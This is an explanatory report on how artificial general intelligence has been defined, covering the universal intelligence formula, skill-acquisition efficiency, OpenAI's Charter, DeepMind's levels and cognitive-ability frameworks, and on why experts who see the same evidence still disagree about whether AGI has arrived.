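# Defining AGI for Expert Panels and Benchmarks: Why the Term Is Vague and Who Should Judge

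## What have people meant by "AGI"?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking or work. Researchers have used the phrase since 1997 without agreeing on a more exact definition, and for much of that time little depended on the answer. Now people use the term in forecasts, bets, contracts and company announcements as if everyone knew what would count. Suppose two people bet in 2026 on whether AGI will exist by the end of 2030. To settle the bet, they need a definition, a way to measure whether a system meets it, a judge to assess the measurements, and a decision rule for turning the judge's findings into a yes or no. A forecast that will be scored later and a contract with an AGI clause need the same four things. Without them, whoever is losing can claim that AGI hasn't arrived yet or that it arrived years ago.

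A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Somebody still has to argue that a certain score on it amounts to AGI. An *operational definition* states a concept as observable tests, so that different people who apply it should reach the same answer. "A temperature of 38°C or more under the tongue" is an operational definition of fever; "feeling hot and unwell" is not. *Resolution criteria* are the written rules for how and when a forecasting question closes, and with what answer. For the fever, they would name the thermometer, the hour, the person who reads it and what happens if the thermometer breaks. Most definitions of AGI also need a *comparator*, the group of humans the machine is measured against. Whether a system qualifies depends a good deal on whether those humans are average adults, graduates or the best people in a profession.

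### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud first used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reproduces his wording in its briefing *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can take in general knowledge and reason with it, and could serve almost anywhere in "industrial or military operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". His definition combines two criteria, how a machine compares with a brain and whether it could take over a person's job. The second later reappeared in corporate definitions.

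Hardly anyone picked the phrase up from Gubrud. In 2001 Shane Legg, later a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested it to Ben Goertzel as a book title, without knowing that anyone had used it before. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), which Legg co-wrote, tells this history. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited the book, which came out in 2007. Its definition of AGI requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", an ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and an ability to learn to solve problems that the system didn't know about when it was created. The definition doesn't compare the system with humans, so a machine could satisfy it while being fairly unintelligent by human standards.

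The people around Goertzel wanted a name to rally around more than a test. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains that some researchers looked at projects like Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, and felt that their field had shrunk to mastering one game at a time. Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that talk of building real thinking machines could get you written off as "a nutcase". Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, heard "AGI" as a put-down of everyone whose goals were narrower, and she points out that much of that narrow work later fed into the general systems.

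Since then the meaning has drifted in at least two ways. First, it stopped including physical skills. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected machines that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. A later test, often credited to Steve Wozniak, was whether a robot could walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Robots remained bad at such tasks, and according to Mitchell, physical tasks then gradually disappeared from common definitions, until AGI meant roughly what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

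Meanwhile, people came to expect a higher level of intelligence from AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google complained to Musser that many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence, or even consciousness. He treats generality and level as separate dimensions, so he considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general but barely articulate. On that view AGI has already arrived, as he and Peter Norvig announced in a 2023 essay. OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived, or become imminent, with its model GPT-6 Astra. Both claims can be sincere, since they use different definitions. The definitions below are those other writers cite most, and each specifies something the others leave vague.

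### Reward across every possible environment

Six years after suggesting the name AGI, Legg published a formula for intelligence with Hutter in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). They wanted to define machine intelligence in general, not AGI specifically, but generality is central to their definition. They collected informal definitions of intelligence from experts, condensed them into an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed each part of that phrase mathematically.

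The setting is a game of turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent answers with an action, the environment sends another observation and reward, and so on. Almost any task fits. In one of their examples two coins fly into the air, the agent guesses how many heads will come up, and it earns a reward if it guesses right. With fair coins it should always guess one. With biased coins a clever agent notices after a while and changes its guess. The measure of an agent's intelligence is then

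$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where the symbols mean the following.

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$, over the whole future. Legg and Hutter admit only environments in which this total never exceeds 1, so that they needn't choose how much less a late reward is worth than an early one.
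- $E$ is the set of all such environments that a computer could in principle simulate.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is a weight that halves with every extra bit needed to describe the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The environments can't all count equally because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. Nobody considers 58 the intelligent answer, although there is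 a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

Deep Blue gets a very high reward in one environment, chess, which has a small weight, and almost none elsewhere. A crude program that only keeps a table of which action led to reward after which observation gets a higher total, because it gains a little in almost every environment. This ranking matches what people mean when they call chess machines narrow.

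Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$. To be certain that a program is the shortest one for its job, you would have to know what every shorter program does, but some of those never stop running, and no general method can tell which. So $K$ can only be approximated, and a real test could try an agent on only finitely many environments. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this but didn't consider it an objection. They point out that mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity, even though no set of tests can rule out every regularity. Redefining randomness as passing a set of tests would, they argue, be a mistake. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness tried to build a practical test from the formula. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the score as its formal grounding and calls it hypothetical.

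The weights can also be disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for ranking those environments. The weights can also depend heavily on the choice of reference computer. Changing it shifts $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, which is trivial for a very long description, but a shift of 20 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by about a million.

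A simpler problem with using Legg and Hutter's formula to settle a bet on AGI is that it sets no threshold score. They didn't know what a human would score, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might already score higher, given how much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

### How fast a system learns

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued that intelligence is the process that produces skill, not the skill itself. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a system can excel at almost any fixed task and still be helpless when the task changes. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taken "with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of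 practice on tasks that neither could foresee, the more intelligent one ends up better at them.

He wrote this as a formula too. For a system $IS$ that only has to become good enough at each task, and with a few superscripts left off, it is

$$I_{IS,\,scope} = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \, \frac{GD_{IS,T,C}}{P_{IS,T} + E_{IS,T,C}} \right]$$

The average runs over the tasks $T$ in the chosen scope. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value one places on solving it. $C$ is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and $P_C$ is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system to $\theta_T$, so a system that reaches that level half the time gets no credit for the other half.

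The fraction is the core of the formula. In the denominator, $P_{IS,T}$ is the share of a solution that the system already had at the start (its priors), and $E_{IS,T,C}$ is the relevant new information it picked up in training (its experience). In the numerator, $GD$ is generalisation difficulty, a number between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the simplest program that performs perfectly in training also works in the test, and it rises as more of the solution has to come from elsewhere. Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the test point −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores the training points and uses the label of the nearest one gets it right.

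A system that starts out knowing how to do a task therefore scores badly on it, however well it performs. Chollet disagrees here with anyone who judges by performance alone, and his view has odd-looking consequences for language models, which are trained on a large part of what people have written. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, shares the intuition. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than us and learned much better from it.

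The measure's weak point is how much it depends on the evaluator's choices. Chollet says explicitly that it depends on the scope, and that the task values and skill thresholds are subjective. An evaluator interested in human-like intelligence gives weight only to tasks that matter to humans, and an evaluator who chose differently would get a different number for the same system. The fraction also uses the same kind of program-length quantity as Legg and Hutter's measure, so it can't be computed exactly either; Chollet speaks of a "computable approximation". One can also accept everything he wrote about learning and still doubt, as *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) does, that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet offered his definition as a guide for new benchmarks, not as the one true definition, and the same paper introduces one such benchmark, ARC, whose successors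 are discussed later in this report.

### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's Charter, from April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", without using a formula or a theory of the mind. This returns to Gubrud's second idea but leaves out military use. The definition has an obvious appeal because work is what employers, governments and investors care about, and a system that really did outperform people at most of it would be hard to dismiss by arguing about what intelligence is.

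But the sentence is hard to apply. "Most" might refer to tasks, occupations, hours or wages, and these measures can differ widely, since an AI could beat people at the majority of distinct office tasks while most of the wage bill still went to jobs it couldn't do. "Humans" might mean the typical worker or the best one, and "outperform" might mean doing the work better, more cheaply, or both. Physical work is a large part of any economy and the wording doesn't exclude it, whereas METR, for its own briefing, limits AGI to automating the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including months-long projects. What counts as economically valuable can also change. When machines take over a kind of work, its price tends to fall, so some work that was economically valuable in 2018 may no longer be when someone applies the definition.

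The Charter can still serve as a statement of purpose, but it couldn't settle a bet, because it specifies no measurement or judge and its threshold is one ambiguous word. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have stopped looking for a sharp line. In a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American, he said he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time" and expected that he and his interviewer wouldn't agree even on the year.

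Others have tried to turn the economic approach into a numerical threshold. Satya Nadella of Microsoft has spoken of 10% growth in world output. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly used $100 billion in profit as a marker, which had consequences for their contract. Such figures are easy to check, but they may not reflect anything about the AI itself, because growth and profit also depend on prices, competitors and regulators.

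### Levels of depth and breadth

Researchers at Google DeepMind took the opposite course to OpenAI and gave up on the single line. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade systems on depth, meaning how well they perform, and on breadth, meaning how wide a range of tasks they perform at that level. Below the scale sits software with no AI in it. Above that come five levels of depth:

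- Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults (*Defining AI Agents* (2026) has "Exceptional" for this one).
- Superhuman: better than every human.

Breadth has two values, narrow and general. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is Virtuoso Narrow AI. ChatGPT, at the time of writing, was Emerging AGI because it could do a wide range of non-physical tasks, but most of them not very well. So it is consistent to say that AGI already exists and that its higher levels don't.

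The scheme rests on six principles, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists in a summary of the paper. Several of them are contested in the dispute over what AGI means. The focus on capabilities, not processes, conflicts with Chollet's view that the process is what matters. The focus on potential, not deployment, means that a system can qualify before any employer uses it, so profit and growth don't count as evidence. Because the scheme describes a path instead of an endpoint, the day AGI arrives, which bettors most want to know, is undefined unless they say which level they mean.

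"Competent AGI" would be a reasonable term to use in a bet, but its percentiles are less precise than they sound. As Scientific American pointed out, Morris and her colleagues didn't specify which tasks to use, how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one, or how to establish the human skill levels. For translating legal documents from Portuguese, for example, the skilled adults might be professional legal translators or anyone who speaks both languages well, and the median skill of those two groups differs a lot. Morris told the magazine that finding the right tasks was still an active area of research.

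Giving breadth only two values has also drawn criticism. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, think that generality comes in degrees and propose five levels, based on the number and variety of tasks an agent has mastered. Readers also disagree about how the paper that gives breadth two values classifies current chatbots. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that it classifies them as Emerging AGI, as does METR. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that it classifies them as competent narrow AI and not as any level of genuine AGI.

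### Ten abilities from human testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies the missing list of tasks by borrowing one from psychologists, who have been making such lists for people for a century. It requires an AGI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Eric Schmidt and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for language models, so the definition has support from people who disagree about much else.

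To make it measurable, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by giving people many kinds of mental test and working out statistically which scores rise and fall together. It places general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as reasoning or visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Kevin McGrew, who combined the two earlier theories it came from, is also a co-author. Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten abilities from the theory and give each one 10% of the total score, with 100% signifying AGI. They graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, and the results below show how many of the ten possible percentage points each model earned for each ability.

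| Ability | A sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
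| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; invent no false facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a recorded talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each row combines several narrower scores. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, gives 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for understanding what other people know, and 1 each for planning and for adapting to unstated rules. GPT-5 got half the induction points and missed the one for adaptation. The zeros for long-term memory storage are the most revealing scores, since both models forgot everything between conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers disguise this with workarounds, such as giving a model enormous amounts of text at once in place of a memory. The figures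 are a year old and cover no model newer than GPT-5, so they can't show how the models of 2026 would score. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year.

This is much closer than the Levels of AGI to something a judge could use. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which rates definitions by how well they help someone judge a claim, gives the approach high marks for breadth because prior theory fixed the ten domains, so nobody can drop an awkward one after seeing the results. It also notes that covering ten domains is different from coping with unfamiliar conditions, which was Chollet's concern, and that Hendrycks and colleagues, rather than the prior theory, determined how to adapt the tests to machines. One of their choices was which abilities to leave out. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*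 (2026) compares the ten domains with the sixteen broad abilities in McGrew's list and finds six physical or sensory ones missing. Hendrycks and colleagues say they deliberately left out motor skills and touch to measure mental rather than physical abilities.

The total score is the weakest part of the definition. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a plain average lets a high score in one ability hide the complete absence of another. GPT-5 averages 57% in the current version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper (*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* quotes 58%), but if its ten scores were multiplied and the tenth root taken, the result would be zero, because one of them is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede the point. They note that a system could reach 90% with no long-term memory and be badly impaired, so they advise publishing the whole profile of scores. The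 problem is less serious at the 100% threshold, which no system can reach with an ability missing, than at lower scores, where readers may take 57% to mean "more than halfway to AGI".

A deeper objection comes from psychology, where "general intelligence" refers to the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on the others, not to having many abilities. Krakauer looked for the same pattern in AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, a single underlying factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, against 40–60% in typical human batteries. The models were therefore very general in the psychologists' sense, but that doesn't measure how capable they were. Among models released from September 2024 on, the factor accounted for 64% of the variation on a four-benchmark battery, but that figure is based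 on only four models and Krakauer treats it as provisional. He also warns that later models are better at nearly everything, which by itself raises the correlations between benchmarks.

A judge would face two more practical problems. The definition consists of task descriptions with examples rather than a dataset, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to grade by hand, accepting that different graders may publish different scores. Full marks also require mastery of every tested area, which is more than "well-educated adult" suggests, and many graduates would presumably fall short.

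Burnell and colleagues responded in March 2026 with a framework based on human cognition. They complain that earlier efforts, including Chollet's and Hendrycks's, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance. Their list also has ten entries, but not the same ten: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning, plus problem solving and social cognition, which draw on the other eight. They would measure speed separately, whereas Hendrycks gives it a tenth of the marks.

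Their procedure has three stages. First, evaluators give the AI system a broad set of private tasks for each faculty, and an independent third party checks the tasks and results. Second, evaluators give the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school. Third, evaluators calculate the percentage of that sample the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile. A system might beat the median person or 99% of the sample in every faculty, or it might excel in some faculties and fall below the median in others. They expect a system with such an uneven profile to struggle with some real work, but they do not say which profiles would count as AGI.

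DeepMind's 2023 paper compared AI with adults skilled at a given task, whereas the 2026 framework compares it with a general sample of adults. "Above the 50th percentile" is therefore a much lower bar in 2026 than it was in the 2023 levels. The framework so far includes only hypothetical profiles. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good existing tests are public, so a model may have seen the answers in training. Burnell and colleagues were working with academics on private replacements.

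Only two of these texts, *Levels of AGI* and *A Definition of AGI*, give a numerical threshold that could be used in a bet, and whoever drafted the bet would still have to appoint a judge.

| Definition | What it counts | Against whom | Threshold for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Expected reward over all computable environments, simple ones weighing most | Nobody; the scale is absolute | None |
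| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | New skill gained per unit of prior knowledge and experience | Nobody in the formula; the evaluator can choose tasks that matter to humans | None; the evaluator sets a sufficient skill for each task |
| OpenAI's Charter | Economically valuable work done with high autonomy | "Humans", unspecified | Outperforming them at "most" of it |
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Performance over a wide range of non-physical tasks | Unskilled humans at the lowest level, skilled adults above it | Five levels: Emerging, then the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, then better than everyone |
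| *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Ten cognitive abilities with equal weights | A well-educated adult with mastery in every tested area | 100% |
| Cognitive profiles (Burnell and colleagues) | Ten cognitive faculties, each with its own result | A representative sample of adults with upper secondary education | None fixed; percentiles for each faculty |

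## Why can two people see the same evidence and disagree about AGI?

The two people who bet on AGI could accept every test result and still disagree about who won. Something like this happened in 2023, when a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, people largely agreed about what the model had done but argued over whether it counted as general intelligence. The preprint also checks the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It compares this claim with five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed under definitions based on task performance and failed under those based on levels of capability, psychological testing and learning efficiency. Economic definitions gave no verdict without evidence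 that machines were replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exact tally means little, but it illustrates how the verdict on a single claim can depend on the definition used.

People who agree on the evidence can still disagree about whether a system is AGI because the term has no sharp boundary, because they weigh abilities differently, or because they have different views on which achievements deserve the name.

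### No sharp line

One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. If you accept both statements, you have to conclude that a million grains aren't a heap either. This is the heap paradox, and it arises because "heap" is vague. The word has clear cases at both ends and *borderline cases* in between, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. "AGI" is vague in the same way. A program that can do one office task isn't AGI, and it's hard to believe that a program that can do 3,999 tasks would become AGI by learning one more.

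This kind of vagueness is easy to handle with an arbitrary cutoff. Many countries treat people as adults at 18, although nobody matures overnight, and two bettors could choose a pass mark for AGI in the same way. But people disagree about more than the cutoff. Some think current systems clearly qualify as AGI, and others think they clearly don't. If they differed only over where the line falls, they would agree about which of two systems was closer to it and argue only about systems somewhere in the middle.

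### Several abilities and no agreed weights

Heaps differ mainly in how many grains they contain. AI systems differ in many ways that could affect whether someone calls them AGI, including these:

- The comparator: "better than the average human" is a much lower standard than "better than the best surgeon".
- The range of tasks: a list made up of exam questions favours current models more than a list drawn from a month of somebody's job.
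- Reliability: a system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a ten-step job without a mistake only about 35% of the time.
- Cost: a system might do an accountant's work well but at ten times an accountant's wage.
- Autonomy: one system may work for days from a single instruction while another needs a person to check every step.
- Learning after training: a new employee gets better over several months, and a model that forgets each conversation doesn't.
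- Physical work: a system that can diagnose a broken boiler may have no way of repairing it.

Suppose everyone accepts a hypothetical system's scores on four of these dimensions, where 100 means as good as a skilled adult. Ruth mainly wants good answers to a wide range of questions. Omar wants to know whether he could use the system instead of hiring someone. Both call a system AGI if the weighted average of its scores is at least 75.

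| Dimension | Score | Ruth's weight | Omar's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | 95 | 50% | 20% |
| Reliability | 80 | 30% | 30% |
| Autonomy | 60 | 10% | 25% |
| Learning after training | 30 | 10% | 25% |
| **Weighted average** | | **80.5** | **65.5** |

Ruth calls the system AGI and Omar doesn't, and neither has made a mistake. Evidence that it can do even more kinds of task wouldn't make them agree. If its score for range of tasks rose to 100, Ruth's average would be 83 and Omar's 66.5. For Omar to call it AGI, its learning score would have to rise from 30 to 68, with everything else unchanged. If a second system scored 70 on everything, Ruth would rank it below the first and Omar would rank it above. So they disagree even about which system is closer to AGI, which wouldn't happen if they differed only over how high a system must score to count as AGI.

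Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that there are no correct weights for combining different tasks into one measure of intelligence. Suppose someone listed every type of task, weighted and scored each one, and added a penalty for gross incompetence at anything important. This model might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, but there would always be another model, about as plausible, that gave a very different answer. Humans don't provide a neutral set of weights either. People find language easy and abstract logic hard, have very limited working memory, and can pursue their goals only in a few environments, which don't include the deep sea or interstellar space.

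Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, with errors that few people would make. So neither a silly mistake nor a high IQ score is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence. But a system that scored at least 75 on all four dimensions would still satisfy Ruth, Omar and anyone else who used that pass mark and those dimensions, whatever weights they chose. Disputes over weights are worst when a system's abilities are very uneven, as in the GPT-5 profile above.

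### What people want the word to honour

Ruth and Omar could say that they are using two different indices. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) tried to explain why people often refuse to do that. If facts can be classified in several ways, he wrote, it would normally be absurd to insist on one of them. But when the classification gives credit for an achievement, people have a reason to fight for the version that credits what they value. People arguing about whether a picture is painted in oils can assume that they all use "oils" in the same way, but people arguing about whether it is a work of art usually can't assume that they share a meaning of "work of art".

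Gallie illustrated this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. Some teams concentrate on the speed of their bowling and others on direction, height, swerve or spin. There are no points and no official judges. The champions are whoever plays the game best, and each team's supporters go on calling their own team the true champions even when another has the largest following. He called a concept *essentially contested* if it meets five conditions:

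1. It gives credit for something valuable.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders of importance.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, has some appreciation of their criteria, and defends its own use against theirs.

Gallie then considered the objection to his own account that the supporters might just be confused, and that speed bowling and straight bowling are two different games with one name. He answered that they are competing at the same game if all the teams developed their styles by imitating a common *exemplar*, such as an admired early team whose play each of them tries to revive. Bowker (2026), *When I say essentially contested concept*, describes the exemplar as the common ancestor that each side claims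 to represent truly.

AGI fits the five conditions fairly well. People treat it as a momentous achievement, it has many parts, and its supporters and critics know each other's criteria. The exemplar is harder to identify. Humans are the obvious candidate, and people do admire different things in them. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* treats cooperation as the foundation of human intelligence and also stresses bodily experience, neither of which a written exam tests. But Legg and Hutter's measure makes no reference to humans, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", which would leave nothing to imitate. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* leaves the question of the exemplar open and takes from Gallie only the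 prediction that better evidence about what systems can do won't be enough to end the argument.

That prediction is plausible for public arguments about who deserves credit for AGI or whether a new era has begun. Evidence can still change some minds, just as good play can win over uncommitted supporters in Gallie's championship example. The prediction applies less to bettors, who want a payout rule and don't need the term to confer honour.

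### The exchange in *Nature*

On 2 February 2026, *Nature* published "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", a Comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes much of their argument. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They concede that there is no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but they think we can recognise clear cases without one. For example, humans clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't.

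They require a general intelligence to have breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in those domains. They don't require it to be perfect, do everything, work as a human mind does or surpass humans, as Erika Johnson explains in an article for the university. No individual human is perfect or universally skilled, so it would be unfair to ask this of a machine.

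Their evidence comes in three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what Turing's test checks. Other researchers at the same university found in March 2025 that judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues conclude that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. They accept behaviour as evidence because we judge each other's intelligence by it, without looking inside anyone's head.

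Much of the Comment answers objections. Chen and colleagues compare language models, which don't set their own goals, to the Oracle of Delphi, which they picture as giving accurate answers only when asked. They answer the objection that models have no bodies by pointing out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. In response to the objection that models invent facts, they note that people also have false memories and state them confidently. Models need far more data than children, and they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year.

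Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature*, and Marcus published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, on his newsletter. In the longer version, they accuse Chen and colleagues of confusing good results on particular tasks with intelligence, and of reaching their conclusion by redefining AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence that carries over to new situations, citing Legg and Hutter, Goertzel, and Hendrycks and colleagues.

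Quattrociocchi and colleagues have several kinds of evidence for the first accusation. Companies train models on benchmarks or on data that closely resemble them, so scores can rise without matching improvement elsewhere. Medical studies found that models kept answering accurately when key inputs were missing but became unstable after minor changes in the cases. When people and models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions, they often reached the same final ratings, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while models tended to give confident ratings anyway. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also recall a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, though nobody concludes from this that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

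The economic evidence in the reply is weaker. It includes two studies from 2023, which predate the models Chen and colleagues had in mind, and a projection that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Slow adoption could keep such numbers low even if AI systems were very capable. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object to economic definitions of AGI, so it is a little odd for them to treat modest economic effects as evidence against AGI.

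| Point of difference | Chen and colleagues | Quattrociocchi and colleagues | A dispute about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do high scores reflect broad competence? | Yes, across many domains | Often not, because of training aimed at the tests | Facts |
| Do models cope with unfamiliar cases? | Well enough to count as flexible | Not reliably, even after modest changes | Facts, then the word |
| What did "AGI" originally mean? | A machine of the kind Turing imagined | Flexible competence in new situations | Facts about past usage |
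| How many odd errors may a general system make? | Some, since humans err too | Few, since reliability is essential | The word |
| Is human-like behaviour enough? | Yes, as it is when we judge people | No, the process behind it matters | Mostly the word |

Experiments could settle the first row and the factual part of the second. If someone measured how often a model fails on unfamiliar medical cases, both sides could accept the number and still disagree about whether a model that fails that often counts as a general intelligence.

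The disagreement in the last row is partly factual. Commenting at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin pointed out that a large enough look-up table, which stores a ready-made answer to every possible input, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He argued that we judge other people by their behaviour because we already know they have human brains, and that we don't know anything similar about a computer. How a system produces its answers is therefore relevant evidence even for someone who cares only about what it can do, because two systems with the same test results may behave differently on the next test.

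Vannacci (2026) took this further in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. Engineers designed language models to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and he thinks this known mechanism explains their behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. To establish AGI, he would require behaviour that the mechanism can't fully explain. It's hard to see how any computer program could meet that condition, although Vannacci says he doesn't consider AGI impossible in principle. If neuroscientists completely explained human behaviour, the same rule would seem to imply that humans aren't intelligent either.

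### Has anyone moved the goalposts?

Each side accuses the other of moving the goalposts. The accusation is fair if the same people state a standard, see the result, and then change the standard only because they dislike the result.

People have long accused AGI sceptics of moving the goalposts. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* presents the case for this charge, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of chess, which people regarded as a pinnacle of human intellect until machines mastered it. But chess was a proxy for broader ability. People assumed that anything able to play it brilliantly could do much else, and Deep Blue showed they were wrong, so it was legitimate to drop the proxy. In *Summits and Goalposts*, gus1365199 describes such abilities as false summits and finds the usual accusation "too quick".

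Whether someone has moved the goalposts also depends on which standard they held before. Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 definition and Chollet's 2019 definition both stressed learning, so people who ask for it now haven't changed the standard. Critics of the Turing test haven't either, since Maudlin's look-up table is a very old objection. The charge is fair against anyone who once accepted human-level performance and now demands perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries. Almost no human could meet those demands, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues don't make them.

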